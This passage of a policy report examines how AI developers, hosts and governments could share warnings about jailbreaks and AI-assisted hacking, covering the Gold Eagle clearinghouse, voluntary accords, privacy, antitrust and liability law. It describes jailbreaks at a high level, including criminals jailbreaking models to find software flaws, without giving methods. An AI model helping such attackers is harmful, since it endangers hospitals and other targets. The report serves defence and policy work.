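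Deciding whom to warn would be difficult, because each additional recipient could leak the jailbreak. Suppose each has a 2% chance of leaking it before the others have fixed it, and that leaks are independent. If the clearinghouse warns five developers, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10%. If it also warns 45 hosts and wrappers, the chance is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. But if it leaves them out, an attacker who finds the jailbreak on their own can keep using it at those 45 companies.

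The clearinghouse could give developers and large cloud providers the jailbreak itself, and give smaller companies a filter that blocks it. For open-weight models, it would have to notify the hosts as well as the developer. A proposal to notify only "labs" would miss many of the deployers that most need the warning.

### Software flaws and misuse

The US government has created a clearinghouse too, but for information about software flaws. Suppose Claude Mythos finds a flaw in a hospital's appointment-booking software. The software's maker needs to know so that it can write a fix. Every hospital that installs the fix is then protected against attacks on that flaw, whichever model the attacker uses.

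Suppose a criminal jailbreaks another model and has it find the same flaw. Repairing the booking software stops that attack, but the criminal can use the same jailbreak to find flaws in other programs. To prevent this, AI providers need to know the jailbreak and perhaps the criminal's account details, which are no use to the maker of the booking software.

The White House's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directed the Treasury to form a voluntary clearinghouse within 30 days to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of repairs. The White House (2026) launched it in July under the name Gold Eagle and said it was already receiving reports of flaws and deciding which to fix first.

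Gold Eagle brings AI developers together with banks, utilities and other operators of essential services. Officials worked with the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University to build its system for receiving reports, according to CyberScoop's *White House details 'Gold Eagle' clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*. The institute also houses the CERT Coordination Center. Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026), a Reuters report, says that developers of open-source models take part, though the national cyber director didn't say which ones.

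The law firm Mayer Brown's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) lists what the announcement left open, including who can join, how long members keep a flaw to themselves and whether a software company may warn customers outside the group. These details matter because if large hospitals learn of a flaw in their booking software a month before a small clinic does, the clinic becomes the easiest target. The announcement also doesn't specify whether anyone has promised to write or install fixes.

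A jailbreak report to Gold Eagle would fall outside the purpose set out in the order. But the same institute runs both reporting systems, so it would be well placed to forward the report.

### Reporting to the government

The White House Accord of September 2026 is a voluntary pledge signed by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have since agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31 and to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31. Neither of these later commitments requires a company to warn another about an attack.

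The accord's members also differ from the Forum's. *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Microsoft and Amazon attended the event but didn't sign the accord. Nvidia and SpaceX signed but aren't in the Forum. The table shows how little the main arrangements have in common.

| Arrangement | Who takes part | What they exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Six developers, three of them with large cloud businesses | Jailbreaks, threats and dangerous capabilities |
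| Gold Eagle | Federal agencies, AI developers and operators of essential services | Software flaws and repairs |
| White House Accord | Six companies, four of them also in the Forum | Nothing under the published deadlines |
| Open Secure AI Alliance | Nvidia, Hugging Face and dozens of others | Open security tools |
| Planned federal reporting system | AI companies and the government | Warnings of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks |

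The system in the last row is a project of the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on AI. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, a defence official and one of the task force's vice chairs, will build it. The task force adopted its charter on October 15, so its 120 days run until mid-February 2027. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that it also commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers.

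A government system could gather reports from companies that would never join the same industry group, but its value to other companies depends on what the government sends back. If OpenAI reported Leila's jailbreak and officials only filed it, Google's model would be no safer. The task force also seems to lack the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the part of government with the most experience of such exchanges. *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) notes that the agency is absent, although it does contribute to Gold Eagle.

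Companies may also hold information back if they expect punishment. The task force's leaders told companies in October that they would not tolerate late notification or inadequate repairs. The Frontier Model Forum argues that sharing loses its value quickly when participants fear penalties, and that a company will share less if a voluntary warning can trigger a formal duty to report. The Forum's members have an interest in avoiding penalties, but the Fable 5 episode supports the argument, because Amazon's warning led to the shutdown of Anthropic's product. Another company in Amazon's position might now hesitate to tell officials about a jailbreak.

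On November 12 the task force discussed how banks, energy companies and emergency services could report AI-powered attacks without worrying about legal consequences. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), which draws on Reuters, says members also discussed standards for how developers report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information. The task force has not adopted any rules so far.

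### What intelligence agencies know

Anthropic could see that the virology platform's users had links to military research institutes, but not whether any of those institutes had a weapons programme. An intelligence agency might know that, but it wouldn't normally know what the scientists had asked Claude.

*Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) proposes an AI threat fusion center, an office where people from different organizations combine what they know. Hersman argues that the government and Anthropic had to improvise during the Fable 5 dispute because they had no routine way to establish the facts together. She expects biology to be harder than hacking, because companies and agencies already share information about cyberattacks but have no established channel for biological threats, and much of what the government knows is classified. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy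 has proposed a similar federal office, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology wants agencies to share intelligence with developers.

The argument is persuasive for a few serious cases like the virology platform. It is a weaker reason to send large amounts of user data to intelligence agencies, because most of the state-linked research that Anthropic examined was ordinary civilian science. An agency could instead send companies the names of institutes of concern, and the companies could search their own records. Sharing the names would reveal something about the agency's sources, so the agency might agree to do it only for the most dangerous institutes.

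### Counterparts outside the United States

Other governments' systems for software flaws are also more developed than their systems for AI misuse. In July 2026, American, British, Dutch and Japanese security bodies issued joint guidance on best practices. Inside Privacy's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* lists this guidance among official efforts to improve how people disclose flaws. The British and American governments have also tested an AI model, Kimi K3, together.

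The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. These reports go to a regulator, so the requirement doesn't ensure that other companies affected by a jailbreak learn about it. Since 2021, China has required makers of network products to report software flaws to its industry ministry within two days. The same rules restrict sharing undisclosed flaws with foreign organizations other than the product's maker. The rules weren't written for jailbreaks, but a Chinese researcher who found one that affected both DeepSeek and Claude might want legal advice before sending it to an international clearinghouse.

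### Competition law

Competing companies have to be careful about what they agree on. In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, according to the Associated Press. They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement when they publicly supported slowing AI development. Anthropic's chief executive had asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption covering safety talks, while OpenAI's had said safety work didn't need to wait for one.

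The lawsuit is about slowing development, which could leave customers with worse products or higher prices, but telling a competitor about a jailbreak has neither effect. The US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission said in 2014 that properly designed exchanges of cybersecurity information were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The Forum's members have shared jailbreaks under legal safeguards since 2025. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the experts who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance seems the better choice for jailbreaks, because a broad exemption could also protect agreements that have little to do with safety.

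Antitrust law is a small obstacle to sharing information about attacks, but a larger one if companies also agree on whom to punish. If five providers agreed to ban anyone whom one of them had banned, a small company that builds a rival product on Claude could lose access to every leading model after a dispute with Anthropic, and might reasonably call this a boycott. That claim is much weaker if each provider receives the warning but makes its own decision, as Lantern's rules require.

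### Privacy law

Privacy law restricts sharing a list of suspects much more than sharing a jailbreak with the personal details removed. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows a company to use personal data for a legitimate interest, such as preventing fraud, but the company must show that it needs the data and that the customer's interests don't outweigh its own. People generally have a right to see and correct the data a company holds about them. Stricter rules apply to data about criminal offences, which might include a note that a customer seems to be planning an attack.

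A provider could probably justify telling another about an account that used a stolen key, since it has good evidence and the victim wants the thief caught. Exchanging records about people nobody suspects would be much harder to justify, but companies would need to do this to catch someone who has spread an attack across several of them. Privacy law is therefore a bigger obstacle to stopping combination than to stopping transfer, where sharing the text of the jailbreak may be enough. Private matching could reduce how much each company reveals, but the companies would still need a lawful reason to run the comparison.

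### Liability for what a company knew

Suppose a developer receives Leila's report of a jailbreak on Monday, a criminal uses the jailbreak in an attack on Wednesday, and the developer fixes it on Friday. A victim could use the report to show that the developer knew about the danger. That evidence would be weaker if the developer had never opened the email.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave note a 2024 warning from legal scholars that fear of such claims could discourage developers from documenting their models' risks. They suggest that the same fear may also explain why some companies don't answer reports. OpenAI initially supported an April 2026 bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm, which shows that companies think about liability, although OpenAI later retreated. But the evidence about unanswered reports is indirect. SpaceXAI's silence could equally have come from having too few staff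 to handle reports, and companies also have a legal reason to answer, since a court might hold them responsible for ignoring a warning.

This could be the most serious legal obstacle, because it affects even the simplest kind of sharing. A law could reduce it by barring plaintiffs from using the report itself as evidence, while keeping the developer liable if it failed to make a reasonable repair in time. Full immunity would go too far, because a company could then leave a reported jailbreak unfixed without facing liability.

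### A protection that keeps expiring

The United States already has a law of roughly this kind for cybersecurity. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that share signs of a cyber threat with the government or each other. The protection covers antitrust claims, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Through September 2026* adds that the act limits how regulators can use what companies share. Companies must remove personal information they know isn't directly related to the threat.

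It is uncertain how much of this applies to AI misuse. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange information about attacks, told Roll Call that the act's definitions could cover much of what AI companies need. He would still like Congress to add newer problems such as distillation attacks. A company would probably have a strong claim to protection if it shared details of a stolen key used for hacking, but a weaker one if it shared a jailbreak for designing a biological virus, because that danger isn't to a computer system.

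The act is also due to expire on December 11, 2026. Its original ten years ended in September 2025, and since then Congress has alternated between extending it briefly and letting it lapse. *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) reports that 35 business groups asked Congress in November for another ten years. The House version of the annual defence bill includes the ten-year renewal, but the Senate version doesn't. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, has refused to allow a long renewal unless Congress also restricts government pressure on social media companies over what their users post.

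CNAS (2026) found that sharing slowed during the earlier lapse but didn't collapse. The security chief of the health sector's sharing group saw less willingness to give threat information to the government, and some companies involved their lawyers more often before sharing. Daniel hasn't noticed much change among organizations that already share, but he thinks the uncertainty may have discouraged others from starting. For AI, another lapse would do more damage by discouraging organizations from starting to share than by slowing existing sharing, because the Forum's six members have already built their arrangement and the hosts and smaller developers outside it would all be newcomers.
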